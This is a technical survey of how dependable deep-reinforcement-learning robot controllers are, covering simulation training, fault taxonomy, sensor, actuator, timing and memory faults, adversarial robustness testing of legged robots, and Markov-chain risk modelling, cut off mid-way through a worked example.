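# Dependability analysis of deep reinforcement learning in robotics and autonomous systems: methods and open difficulties

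## Learned robot controllers and what it means to depend on them

Deep reinforcement learning (DRL) trains a neural network by trial and error to choose actions that earn high total reward. In a robot, the trained network is called a policy, or learned controller, and it turns what the robot senses into an action. Dependability, an older idea from computer engineering, is the degree to which people can justifiably trust the service a system delivers. It covers reliability, safety, availability and some related properties. Dependability analysis of learned controllers is the attempt to find out how far such trust is justified when nobody explicitly programmed the robot's behaviour.

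Learned robot controllers are already in commercial use. Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* explains that Spot, a four-legged inspection robot, walks through factories and mines using a learned policy alongside an older controller that plans its steps from a physical model. NVIDIA, whose simulator Digit's makers used for training, reports in *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* that by early 2026 the humanoid robot was handling totes for the logistics firm GXO in Georgia and loading washing-machine housings at a Schaeffler plant in South Carolina. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) report that a learned controller turned the small satellite InnoCube to a commanded orientation on 30 October 2025, the first success of its kind in orbit. The commercial accounts give few failure figures. Boston Dynamics put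 the average time between falls under Spot's older controller at hundreds of hours, but said only that the robot was less likely to fall with the learned policy.

### From a laser reading to an action

*Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Dong, Zhao and Huang, 2021) gives a simple example of such a controller, a policy trained to drive a small wheeled robot to a goal area without hitting fixed or moving obstacles. A laser scanner on top of the robot measures the distance to the nearest surface in many directions, out to about three metres. The network takes these distances as input and outputs a forward speed and a turning speed, and a conventional low-level controller drives the motors to match them. The next scan differs from the last partly because the robot has moved, so each action affects what the controller senses next. This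 cycle is called a closed loop.

The mathematical model behind it is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts, (S, A, P, R, γ):

- S is the set of states. For the wheeled robot, a state is a list of laser distances.
- A is the set of actions, here pairs of forward and turning speed.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ if the robot takes action a in state s. Slipping wheels and passing people are reasons why this is a probability and not a certainty.
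- R(s, a) is the reward, a number for each step. The wheeled robot's reward depends on its distance to obstacles and on how sharply it accelerates, and reaching the goal earns far more than anything else.
- γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π assigns an action to every state, and training searches for the π that maximises the expected sum R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … The algorithm Dong and colleagues used trains a second network to estimate this sum for any state and action, and repeatedly adjusts the policy slightly towards actions with higher estimates.

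Djebko and colleagues trained a network to command InnoCube's reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that turn the satellite. They used a discount factor of γ = 0.95 and one decision per second, so a reward or penalty one minute ahead counts for 0.95⁶⁰, less than 5 percent of its full value. Problems that take several minutes to build up therefore have almost no effect on training.

The MDP also assumes that the robot observes the full state of the world. A list of laser distances leaves out whatever stands behind the nearest surface and the direction in which a pedestrian is walking. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a fuller model that separates the true state from the observation and has the policy act on a belief about the state. Once training has ended and the policy is fixed, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, which has states and transition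 probabilities but no choice of action. Several methods of analysis start from this Markov chain.

### Learning in simulation

Learning by trial and error involves mistakes that are too expensive to make on a real robot. Simulators avoid that expense and are also faster. Aljalbout and colleagues note that current ones run thousands of robots at once, faster than real time. InnoCube's wheel network trained for 500 million simulated steps of one second each, or nearly sixteen years. Agility Robotics' *Training a Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* reports that Digit's training covered decades of simulated time in three or four days of computing, with no learning on the physical robot.

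Every simulator has errors, and a policy can score well by exploiting them. Engineers call the difference between the simulated environment and the real one the reality gap. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish this from the performance gap, the difference between how well a given policy does in simulation and in the real world. A common remedy is domain randomization, varying friction, mass, noise and other simulator settings during training so that the policy tolerates variation. In Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one network learns to control thousands of simulated humanoids, each with different physical parameters. For InnoCube, Djebko and colleagues varied the satellite's resistance to turning by up to 15 percent on each axis. They also measured its sensor noise in a vacuum chamber and made the simulated noise 20 percent larger.

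Let ξ be one draw of the settings and J(π, ξ) the expected discounted reward of policy π under those settings. Training with randomized settings maximises the average of J(π, ξ) over all draws, and the engineers choose how likely each draw is. At Boston Dynamics, randomized training produced a policy that was better on average over the simulated environments. The company did not assume that the policy would also be better on customers' robots, and went on to test this.

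### The vocabulary of dependability

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard account of dependability. Its original definition is the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted", which stresses the need for justification. Its alternative definition provides a test for whether a system is dependable. The system must avoid failures that are "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable", so one that fails occasionally can still be dependable.

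They divide dependability into five attributes. Availability is readiness for correct service, meaning, for example, that the wheeled robot is charged and can set off when needed. Reliability is continuity of correct service, so a robot that has set off keeps driving as it should. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings. Integrity is the absence of improper alterations, for instance to the file that holds the network's weights. Maintainability is the ability to be repaired and modified, which for a learned controller mostly means retraining. They treat robustness as a secondary attribute, defined as dependability with respect to external faults.

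A robot's dependability is relative to where and how it is used. Avižienis and colleagues want the acceptable frequency of failures stated for "a given use environment", which is usually made precise with an operational profile, the probability distribution of the situations the robot will meet in use. The profile can affect the failure rate as much as the policy does. Suppose a robot crashes on 2 percent of its trips over wet floor and on 0.01 percent of its trips over dry floor. In a warehouse where one trip in a hundred is wet, it crashes about three times in 10,000 trips. Where half the trips are wet, the same robot crashes about once in a hundred. A crash rate measured over randomized training conditions is therefore not the crash rate for any particular warehouse, because engineers choose those conditions to be broad rather than typical.

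The profile is also harder to specify for a learned controller than for a program that handles independent requests. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, point out that a policy's actions affect which states it encounters. An operator can describe the floors, the traffic and the delivery addresses in advance, but the laser readings depend on how the robot drives, so retraining changes them.

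### Faults where no line of code is wrong

Avižienis and colleagues describe a chain from fault to error to failure. A failure occurs when the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, and it stays dormant until some input activates it.

Suppose the wheeled robot's simulated training contained walls and boxes but no tables. A table's thin legs show up in a scan as a few short distances among many long ones, and the trained weights happen to map this pattern to full speed ahead. This mapping is the fault, and it can lie dormant for months until somebody puts a table in the robot's way. The first scan of the table activates the fault, and the resulting speed command is the error. Perhaps the next scan, from closer up, shows the legs more plainly and the policy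 steers away, in which case the error disappears and nobody learns of it. Otherwise the robot hits the table, and this collision is the failure. The failure of one component is in turn a fault in the system that contains it, so a robot stuck under a table is a fault in the warehouse's delivery service.

The program did its arithmetic correctly, so nothing in this story is a bug in the ordinary sense. An investigator could place the fault in the weights, in the simulator that lacked tables, in the range of randomization or in the reward, and the words "adjudged or hypothesized" allow any of these. The choice matters because it determines what engineers repair. When a Spot robot falls and engineers at Boston Dynamics can reproduce the fall in simulation, they add it to the training or evaluation scenarios and retrain the policy. Retraining can change behaviour in every situation at once, so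 the new policy must also perform no worse in hundreds of scenarios that the robot already handled well.

In this scheme, sensor noise is an external fault. According to Avižienis and colleagues, an external fault causes harm only through a vulnerability, which is an internal fault that allows it to affect the system. A slightly wrong distance reading is harmless if the policy would have chosen nearly the same action with the correct one. They also observe that most faults left in large, complex software are "elusive", with triggers that depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside input. They were describing hand-written programs, but the observation applies at least as well to trained networks.

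### Why the usual assurance does not carry over

Conventional software assurance compares a program with a statement of what it should do. Engineers write requirements, trace each one to the code that fulfils it, and run tests until they have exercised every branch. The last step is meaningless for a neural network, because processing a single laser scan runs practically every line of the program.

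The first step, specifying correct behaviour, is even harder. Nobody can write down the correct forward and turning speed for every possible list of distances, and if someone could, DRL would hardly be needed. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) says that reinforcement learning suits problems where a model of the state space is unknown or hard to specify. The difficulty that leads people to choose the method therefore also makes the resulting controller hard to check. Partial specifications exist, but even a collection of them leaves most situations uncovered. Marzari and colleagues give the example that a robot with an obstacle directly ahead should never choose "forward", for any sensor noise within a stated bound.

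In practice the reward serves as the specification, and it contains only what its designers thought of at the time. InnoCube's reward discouraged fast rotation but set no limit on it. Between the launch and the first test, the satellite's safety limits became stricter and included a maximum of 20 degrees per second on each axis. The controller had never trained under such a limit and might exceed it when turning to a distant target, so a separate monitoring program was ready to switch it off. Djebko and colleagues later retrained the network in simulation with the new limits.

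Because a robot's decisions affect its later sensor readings, checking them one at a time does not show how a whole journey will go. A robot whose heading is off by one degree drifts about 1.7 centimetres sideways for every metre it drives, though no single command looks dangerous. After ten metres, it is 17 centimetres nearer the wall than it should be, and its next decisions depend on laser readings that may be rare in its training. Marzari and colleagues point out more generally that a policy can be robust at every step and still end in an unsafe state, because errors compound over a long run. Feedback can also correct drift, and often does, so one has to examine the closed loop to know which will happen.

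Training a policy to maximise average reward can favour one that occasionally crashes. Suppose a delivery earns 100 points and a crash loses 1,000. A fast policy that crashes once in a thousand trips averages 98.9 points per trip. A cautious policy that never crashes but loses 5 points per trip for being slow averages 95, so training favours the fast one. At fifty trips a day, that robot crashes about every twenty days. A large enough crash penalty would reverse the result, but someone would have to decide how many late parcels equal one injured person to set it. *SMC-ES* (2026), a paper on synthesising controllers with formal guarantees, notes that in safety-critical uses the worst case often matters more than the average. Ordinary testing can miss the problem too, because a policy that crashes once in a thousand trips is quite likely to complete a few hundred without crashing.

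### The robot that drives in circles

A single safety score cannot replace the average reward, because a policy can be safe without completing its task. Dong and colleagues give the example of a policy that makes the vehicle go round in circles, which is safe but unacceptable. Something similar happened in their own training run. Crashes reduced the reward so much that the early policies moved carefully and kept the safety score high, but never reached the goal.

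Dong and colleagues therefore define other properties alongside safety, including how well the robot withstands disturbances and how soon it recovers from a risky position. Judgement is still needed even with more scores, because the properties can conflict. Avižienis and colleagues name availability and safety as a conflicting pair. InnoCube's monitor illustrates this conflict, because each time it shuts down the controller, it protects the satellite but ends the service.

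Analysts assess learned controllers in four main ways, each of which answers a different question. They model risk as a Markov chain to estimate the probability that a mission ends in a crash, for a given policy and level of disturbance. They use formal proof to check whether any starting state in a chosen set can lead to an unsafe one. They search for failures to find out whether there is a concrete situation in which the policy goes wrong, and what that situation looks like. Finally, they count failures over many trials to estimate how often the robot will fail under its operational profile, and how confident they can be in that estimate.

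## How noise and disturbances make a learned controller fail

Each of these methods requires a description of what can disturb the robot. A disturbance is anything that makes the robot or its sensor readings deviate from what is expected, such as sensor noise, a shove or a slippery floor. Where a disturbance enters the closed loop determines how it affects the robot's motion and what might stop it before it does.

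Suppose that in state s the sensor readings are wrong by δₛ and the motors' response by δₐ. The policy then outputs a = π(s + δₛ) instead of π(s), and the next state s′ follows with probability P(s′ | s, a + δₐ). The policy's input often also includes a command from a user or a planning program, and that command may be hazardous. Readings and actions can arrive late. The physics P can differ from training, and even π can change if the memory that stores its weights is faulty. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of training methods meant to resist disturbances, uses a similar classification that omits hardware faults but includes changes in the appearance of objects.

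Feedback corrects most errors before they cause a failure. Pei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand*, trained a robot hand to put a cap on a bottle or a marker, or a plunger into a syringe, without a second hand. On the real hand, the policy lined up the two parts in 52 of 60 trials. Replaying action sequences that had worked in simulation, without any sensing, lined them up in only 3 of 60. Small differences between the simulated and the real hand ruined nearly every replay, but feedback corrected for most of them. Disturbances cause failures when feedback corrects them too late or when they corrupt the feedback itself.

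### Sensor readings and commands

A wrong sensor reading causes harm when the policy acts on it. For example, when a reflection corrupts a walking robot's depth image, the robot may lift a foot for a step that is not there. This tilts its body and camera, so the policy must choose the next action from a worse posture and with another bad image.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PROOF*, tested this on a simulated Go2, a small four-legged robot, by blocking the depth image, inserting large false patches or adding heavy noise. They chose ground that a robot can cross without a camera, and tested three policies that had learned by copying a teacher trained with DRL. A policy not trained to walk without vision failed all 100 attempts on each of five terrains, which ranged from rough flat ground to stairs. A policy that had learned to walk without vision succeeded in 73 to 96 percent of attempts,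 depending on the terrain. Adding a gate that blocks unreliable images raised this to between 95 and 100 percent. The robot could cross this ground without good images, so the falls therefore came from acting on false ones.

Commands can be dangerous even when each one is ordinary. A request to sidestep at half a metre per second is harmless unless the robot has its weight on the wrong leg. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, trained a neural network to make the four-legged robot ANYmal fall over. On simulated stairs, the network first turned the robot into a bad position at the edge, then made it fall. On flat ground, it made the robot fall without turning it first.

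### Actuators

The policy's output is only a target for the motors, and a damaged joint may not reach it. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) lists the faults that researchers study most. A joint can lock, for instance because a gear breaks, or its motor can lose some or all of its power. With no power, the joint swings freely under the robot's weight. *FT-WBC* (2026) defines a locked joint as one whose targets are restricted to within 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) of a fixed position, and a weakened motor as one that delivers only a fraction of the intended torque.

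An actuator fault changes the effect of the policy's actions from what it learned in training. If one leg pushes with half the intended force, the body sinks towards that corner. The policy may respond to the tilt by commanding more force from the same weak leg, which would have worked on a robot without the fault.

Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto (2022), in *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots*, multiplied the torque at each joint i by 1 + δᵢ. They kept each δᵢ constant over time and between −ε and ε, and searched for the most harmful combination. Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints, lost much of its reward once ε reached 0.3. The worst combinations mostly strengthened the joints of the leg that did most of the walking, which then pushed up too hard and tipped the robot over. Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot with 17 joints, walked as well as before even at ε = 0.5.

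Otomo and colleagues suggest that Humanoid fell so often during training that it learned to avoid falling. But they searched only for constant torque errors, and their best search method did no better on Humanoid than random guessing. The result does not show that the robot would withstand torque errors that vary from step to step.

### Timing delays

Latency is the time between a sensor measurement and the resulting action taking effect. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that many simulators hide it because they advance the physics only after the policy has returned an action, so computing takes no simulated time. A real robot keeps moving while its policy computes. If it approaches an obstacle at one metre per second with a delay of a quarter of a second, it is 25 centimetres closer than its policy's input indicates. Late corrections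 also overshoot. A robot that has drifted left may already be coming back when the correction arrives, which then sends it too far right.

Moderate delays can be harmless. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a real robot arm made ten decisions a second and moved smoothly with a total latency of about 40 milliseconds, although it had not trained with varied latency. When the researchers raised the network's computing time from 5 to 60 milliseconds, bringing the total to about 95, the arm began to jitter and performed its task much worse. Low-cost hardware alone can cause most of a delay that long. On the walking robot in *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (2026), a motor takes 76 milliseconds to reach its commanded position.

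The same simulator convention affects tests of other kinds of policy. *Homeward* (2026) concerns policies that plan several movements at once, which engineers usually train by imitation rather than DRL. In the main tests, the simulator paused until each policy finished computing. When the policies received readings a quarter of a second old, their scores fell by 15 to 48 points because they planned movements that the robot had already made.

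### The body and the ground

When mass, friction or contact changes, an action that would have been right in training can have a different result. In *Play2Perfect*, Lum, Kedia and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm and hand to insert pegs, assemble a beam and screw in a furniture leg. The fixture that received each part could not move in simulation, but in the laboratory it was taped to a foam tabletop and could shift when the hand pressed on it. A push meant to correct the alignment could then move the part and fixture together, leaving them as misaligned as before.

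A policy can score well in undisturbed conditions and still be close to failing. On a simplified version of the peg task, one policy reached near-perfect success in simulation by balancing the peg on the thumb instead of gripping it. Under pushes of 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water, it succeeded about 20 percent of the time. A policy first trained to handle many different objects stayed above 75 percent even under the largest pushes.

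Lum and colleagues also recorded how 18 of 60 trials on the real robot failed. The robot ran out of time in six, dropped the part during insertion in five and dropped it while turning it in three. In the other four, the vision system lost track of the part completely. Smaller vision errors may have contributed to some of the other 14, but the researchers could not tell, because they had no independent record of where the parts really were. Failures are much easier to sort by where the disturbance entered when an experimenter introduced it deliberately.

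### Faults in the computing hardware

A policy's weights are stored in memory, where faults can corrupt them. *CREATE* (2026) describes how lowering a chip's voltage flips stored bits and causes logic circuits to finish too late and return wrong results. Engineers may still want to lower the voltage because a small drone whose processor uses less power needs a lighter heatsink and can fly further.

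The damage from a bit flip depends on which bit is flipped. In a weight stored in 8 bits, which has 256 possible levels, flipping the lowest bit moves the weight by one level and flipping the highest moves it by 128. Because results vary so much between flips, experiments need many repeats. *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems* (2021) used 1,000 repeats for each set of injected faults.

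In *BERRY*, Wan, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2023) injected bit errors into a policy that steers a simulated drone around obstacles to a destination. The network occupies 1.1 megabytes, or about nine million bits, so an error rate of 0.01 percent means roughly 900 wrong bits. The table gives the percentage of successful flights, averaged over 500 patterns of faulty bits.

| Share of bits in error | None | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% |
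|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.4 | 84.0 | 78.2 | 69.2 | 48.6 | 33 |
| Training with injected bit errors | 88.8 | 88.6 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 79.2 | 74.8 |

As the errors accumulate, the drone chooses more wrong actions, which lead to detours and collisions. To prevent this, Wan and colleagues calculated each training update twice, once with the correct weights and once with bits flipped at random, and applied both. The resulting policy kept most of its performance despite bit errors, and lost no performance when there were none.

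At a given voltage, the same memory cells fail every time the processor reads them, so rerunning the calculation does not correct the errors. The pattern of bad cells also differs between chips, so two drones with identical software can fly with slightly different policies. A test of one drone therefore does not fully cover the other.

*Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* (2026) deliberately disturbed a processor's clock signal to corrupt the weights of a small deep network. In the most effective trials, all 340 corrupted weights became "not a number", the marker that computers use for undefined results. Any sum or product that includes this marker is also undefined, so such a fault can make the policy's whole output undefined. This fault is easy to detect, whereas a weight that is wrong by 40 levels looks like any other weight.

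### Random, constant and worst-case noise

Errors that enter at the same point can behave differently over time. Zero-mean random noise takes a new value at each step and averages out over many steps. A bias, such as that from a slightly misaligned camera, stays constant throughout a run. Worst-case noise takes the most harmful value within a limit at each step.

The limit makes an exact definition possible. Let s be the true reading and d a distance. Worst-case noise of size d may replace s with any reading in the set

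B_d(s) = {o : ‖o − s‖ ≤ d}.

If ‖·‖ stands for the largest change in any one sensor, then every laser distance may be wrong by up to d, each in its own direction. An attacker is a rule ν that picks one reading from this set at every step, and the worst-case performance of the policy π is

J_worst(π, d) = min over ν of E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, π(ν(sₜ)))], with ν(sₜ) in B_d(sₜ).

An analyst who cares more about falls than reward can replace the sum of rewards with the probability of staying upright. The attacker can choose any constant bias no larger than d, and random noise within that limit cannot do more harm on average than the worst attack. A policy that withstands the worst attack therefore also withstands such biases and noise, but the reverse does not hold.

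A constant error takes a robot further off course than random errors of the same size, because random errors partly cancel. For example, a constant, uncorrected heading error of one degree takes a wheeled robot 17 centimetres off course over ten metres. If the error is instead randomly to the left or right at each of 100 decisions, the robot is typically about 1.7 centimetres off.

Random noise also rarely produces a harmful sequence of sensor errors. For example, a walking robot might fall only if its tilt reading errs to the left at ten decisions in a row and then to the right at the next ten. If each error is independent and equally likely to go either way, noise produces this sequence about once in a million tries (2⁻²⁰). A constant bias never produces it because the error never changes direction. An attacker who controls the reading can produce it every time, in 0.4 seconds if the robot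 makes fifty decisions a second.

Pei and colleagues compared the effects of random noise and bias on their robot hand in simulation. They had trained the policy with random errors of about 1 centimetre in the estimated positions of the parts. On the marker task, it normally earned a reward of about 1,280. Random errors with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres reduced this to 964, and a constant offset of 3 centimetres on top of the usual noise reduced it to 671. A policy without vision earned 338, so even badly offset positions helped on this task. On the syringe task, larger offsets hurt performance more than removing vision did.

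The policy has a memory, so it can average successive readings. Averaging helps against random errors but not against an offset, which remains in the average. Neither type of noise represents a finger covering the part, which can make the vision system lose the part altogether.

Real sensor errors often fall between random noise and a constant offset. Shi and colleagues compared ANYmal's estimate of its orientation with that of a motion-capture system and found that the error did not change sign at every step. A test that adds fresh random noise to each reading is therefore too easy for the policy, even if the noise is the right size.

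### Learning to make a robot fall

Worst-case noise is easy to define but hard to compute, because the number of possible sequences is enormous. Shi and colleagues approximated it by training the attacker with DRL as well. (Fuzzing and other automatic searches pursue the same goal by different means.) The attacker receives the same observations as the walking policy and outputs a disturbance at every step. Its training maximises

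E[Σ γᵗ(−1_alive + r_aux)] − λ ∏ᵢ ‖θᵢ‖_∞.

The term 1_alive equals 1 as long as the robot has not failed, so the attacker loses a point for every step the robot survives. On its own, this would give little guidance until the first fall. The auxiliary reward r_aux therefore pays for signs of trouble:

r_aux = c₁g_z + c₂(ω_x² + ω_y²) + c₃ Σⱼ max(|τⱼ|/τ_lim,ⱼ − 1, 0).

Here g_z is −1 when the robot stands upright and rises as it tips over, ω_x and ω_y measure how fast the body rolls and pitches, and the last sum grows when the torque τⱼ at a joint exceeds its limit.

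The remaining part of the objective makes the attack smooth. Without it, the attacker learned to switch abruptly between the largest positive and largest negative values, unlike real sensor errors. The matrix θᵢ holds the weights of the attacker's i-th layer. The product of the layers' norms is an upper limit on how much the attacker's output can change per unit change in its input, and λ sets how heavily the objective penalizes a large product.

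Shi and colleagues also tried a simpler objective, minimising the walking policy's own reward. The robot did not fall, but it walked at the wrong speed and wasted effort, because a walking policy's reward mostly depends on things like speed and effort.

The first target was a simple policy that walks without any view of the terrain. The attacker could push the robot's body with up to 100 newtons in each horizontal direction while it walked forward on flat simulated ground. For comparison, the researchers ran four standard push tests within the same limits:

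- a constant push of random size and direction
- random pushes that changed every two seconds
- pushes of maximum strength in random directions, also changing every two seconds
- short random impacts of 0.2 seconds

None of these tests caused a fall in 1,000 trials. The learned attacker succeeded every time.

People also found the weakness hard to exploit. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the same simulated robot, using joysticks that controlled pushes and sideways and turning commands. Only three succeeded, taking 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds on average. An attacker limited to five actions a second and roughly the information on the volunteers' screens needed 1.4 seconds.

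### Three degrees

The second target was much stronger, a policy that a team had used to win the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robot competition in underground tunnels and caves. It uses scans of the terrain ahead and rarely fails in the field. Shi and colleagues limited the attacker to conditions that the robot might meet in practice. The attacker could command speeds of up to 0.5 metres per second in each direction and turns of up to 0.5 radians per second, falsify the robot's estimated orientation by up to 3 degrees about each axis, and apply up to 15 newtons to the feet. No value could change by more than a tenth of its maximum in one step of 0.02 seconds.

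Commands, false orientation and forces on the feet did not make the robot fall when applied separately, but every combination of two did, and so did all three together. Testing the policy against one type of disturbance at a time would not have revealed these failures.

The researchers then repeated the attack on the real robot using only the commands and false orientation, since they could not reproduce the forces exactly. The robot lost its balance with orientation errors of up to 3 degrees but stayed up when the errors were scaled down to 2 degrees, matching the simulation in both cases.

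On flat indoor ground, the robot's own orientation estimate was at times wrong by almost 3 degrees, and such errors tend to grow on rough or slippery surfaces. Errors as large as the attack needs therefore occur in ordinary use. The experiment does not establish how often these errors would follow the harmful sequence while harmful commands arrive at the same moments. Shi and colleagues reasonably call the risk "non-negligible", but estimating the number of falls per year requires an operational profile.

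The same attack method also toppled a simulated robot under a conventional controller, which plans the robot's movements with a physical model, so the attack does not show that learned controllers are more fragile than others.

### Whether domain randomization is enough

Many developers rely on domain randomization to protect a policy against disturbances. Shi and colleagues tested this by training another walking policy with random pushes of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second. An attacker trained with the same 100-newton limit still made the robot fall, although it needed stronger pushes than it did against a policy trained without randomization.

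Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, found an even sharper contrast on the two-legged Unitree G1. In simulation, with the same limits on the random disturbances and the attacker, policies trained with randomization succeeded in 94.4 percent of trials under random disturbances and in none under attack.

The attacker receives a fixed penalty for each step at which it intervenes, so it learns to intervene only when the robot is vulnerable. It did nothing while the robot walked on flat ground, but a few interventions as the robot stepped onto stairs were enough to make it fall. Random disturbances, in training or in testing, seldom produce an error that would cause a fall at such a moment.

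Randomization can also fall short when there is no attacker, because the policy isn't given the conditions of each training run and may learn a compromise among them. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, tested this on simulated robots with weakened or dead joints. On flat ground, an ordinary policy for the Go2 robot earned an average reward of 12.4, and training with randomly weakened joints raised this to 18.2. Adding a network that estimates each joint's remaining strength from the last ten observations and actions, and passing the estimates to the policy, raised it to 36.1. For a robot arm that stacks cubes, random weakening alone did not help. The arm's success rate was 11.1 percent, compared with 12.2 percent after ordinary training and 27.4 percent with the estimates.

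Wang and colleagues' gate for bad camera images also detects a fault and changes behaviour in response. Both methods depend on the fault being recognisable. Blocked images and dead motors can be recognised, but a camera that is 3 centimetres out of place produces normal images.

### What retraining repairs and what it costs

Once an attacker has found a weakness, engineers can train the policy against it. Shi and colleagues retrained the competition-winning policy in simulation, with the attacker active in 5 percent of cases and ordinary randomization in the rest. New attackers then failed to topple it, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. On the real robot, the retrained policy kept its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original had quickly lost it. Retraining caused only small increases in the average error in following speed commands (at most 0.008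 metres per second on any terrain) and the average joint torque (at most 0.42 newton metres).

Retraining a policy against an attacker fixes only the weaknesses the attacker found. In one experiment, Shi and colleagues trained a policy with random pushes from the front and back but none from the side. An attacker soon discovered that sideways pushes made the robot fall, and concentrated on one direction. Retraining fixed that side but left the other weak, which a second attacker exploited. The robot resisted pushes from both sides only after another round of retraining. A failed attack may therefore mean that the policy is sound or that the attacker has missed something, and Shi and colleagues say that their method cannot guarantee finding every weakness.

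Zhang, Cao and colleagues confirm much of this on the humanoid. After retraining, their policies succeeded in 95.7 percent of simulated trials under attack and 97.4 percent under random disturbances. The gain also carried over to real ground with no attacker present, which matters more to users. Each policy made 100 crossing attempts, 20 each on slopes, stairs, gravel, sand and grass. The policy trained with randomization succeeded in 64 and the retrained policy in 90. The improvement was largest on stairs, where success rose from 45 to 85 percent.

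Policies trained against an attacker that intervened constantly performed worse in undisturbed conditions than policies trained with randomization alone. Training against occasional, well-timed attacks avoided most of this loss, but only if the attacker received a suitable penalty for each intervention. If the penalty was too high, the attacker rarely intervened and the policy learned little from the attacks.

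Such results come from researchers who tested a method on the kind of disturbance they designed it for. Chen and colleagues tested 17 methods under 273 combinations of disturbance type and strength, including delays. On average, the methods produced better policies than ordinary training, but both sets of policies became much worse as the disturbances grew. The type of disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict which disturbances it handled well. An engineer who chooses a method designed for sensor noise therefore still has to test the trained policy under sensor noise.

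## Modelling mission risk as a Markov chain

Attacking a policy or exposing it to noise shows that the robot can fail, but an operator also wants to know how likely an ordinary mission is to end in a crash. Dong and colleagues estimate this by reducing the robot's behaviour to a Markov chain whose states are levels of risk, then analysing the chain with probabilistic model checking. In model checking of this kind, an engineer supplies a model with transition probabilities and states a property in a formal language, and a program such as PRISM or Storm calculates the probability that the property holds. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, trace the technique to the 1980s, when researchers wanted to verify algorithms that make random choices.

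The calculation covers every path through the model, so it adds no sampling error. It can also handle very large models, such as the Bluetooth model with more than ten billion states that Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention. The wheeled robot's chain has only five risk levels, so the calculation is easy, but it is hard to know whether such a small chain describes the robot.

### From laser scans to transition probabilities

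The analyst first sorts each moment of a mission by the robot's distance from the nearest obstacle. At negligible risk (N), that distance is more than 3 metres. It is 2 to 3 metres at level B₁, 1 to 2 metres at B₂, and less than 1 metre at B₃. Dong and colleagues call these three B levels "benign failures" because the robot is at some risk but still running. The last state, C, is a crash from which the robot cannot recover. Other machines need other measures of risk, which for an underwater vehicle might be how far it has rolled over.

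A mission then becomes a sequence such as N, N, B₁, B₂, B₁, N. The analyst runs many missions with the same policy and the same level of sensor noise, and counts the steps nᵢⱼ that go from level i to level j. The estimated transition probability is

p̂ᵢⱼ = nᵢⱼ / Σₖ nᵢₖ.

If the robot took 1,000 steps from B₃ and crashed on 20 of them, the estimated probability of crashing on a step from B₃ is 0.02. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed counts most probable.

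This chain ends only in a crash, so Dong and colleagues combine it with a second chain with two states, running and ended. At each step, the mission ends with probability 1/L, where L is the average mission length in steps. The two chains move together, and each state of the combined chain is a pair such as (B₂, running). Every mission starts in (N, running).

### Five properties and their formulas

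The formulas use three combinations of states. A mission is *done* when it has ended without a crash, *critical* when it is still running and the robot is at the highest benign level, and *calm* when it is still running and the robot is at N. P[◊ X] is the probability that X eventually happens, and R[◊ X] is the expected total of a quantity accumulated until X first happens. That quantity is either the number of steps or the deviation, which grows by dᵢ for every step at level Bᵢ, where dᵢ is that level's distance from N.

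| Property | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | P[◊ done] | Probability that the mission ends without a crash |
| Resilience | 1 − R_dev[◊ done] / (d_max · R_steps[◊ done]) | How little a successful mission deviates from N, compared with one spent entirely at the worst level |
| Robustness | P[◊ (critical and then ◊ done)] / P[◊ critical] | Share of critical missions that still end without a crash |
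| Detection | 1 − R_steps[◊ critical] / R_steps[◊ done] | How early in a mission the robot first becomes critical |
| Recovery | R_steps[◊ (critical and then ◊ calm)] − R_steps[◊ critical] | Number of steps from the first critical moment back to N |

Safety here includes any mission that ends without a crash, whether or not the robot reached its goal. The name "detection" is misleading because the formula involves no detector. Dong and colleagues reason that a disturbance is easier to notice if it quickly puts the robot in danger. A robot therefore scores higher the sooner it gets into danger, so it is safer to read the score as a measure of the time to first danger.

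### A worked example

Suppose there is only one benign level, B, which counts as critical. From N, the robot stays at N with probability 0.95 and moves to B with probability 0.05. From B, it returns to N with probability 0.30, stays at B with probability 0.68 and crashes with probability 0.02. Missions last 100 steps on average, so each step ends the mission with probability 0.01.

Let x be the probability of finishing without a crash from N, and y the same probability from B. Then

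x = 0.01 + 0.99(0.95x + 0.05y)

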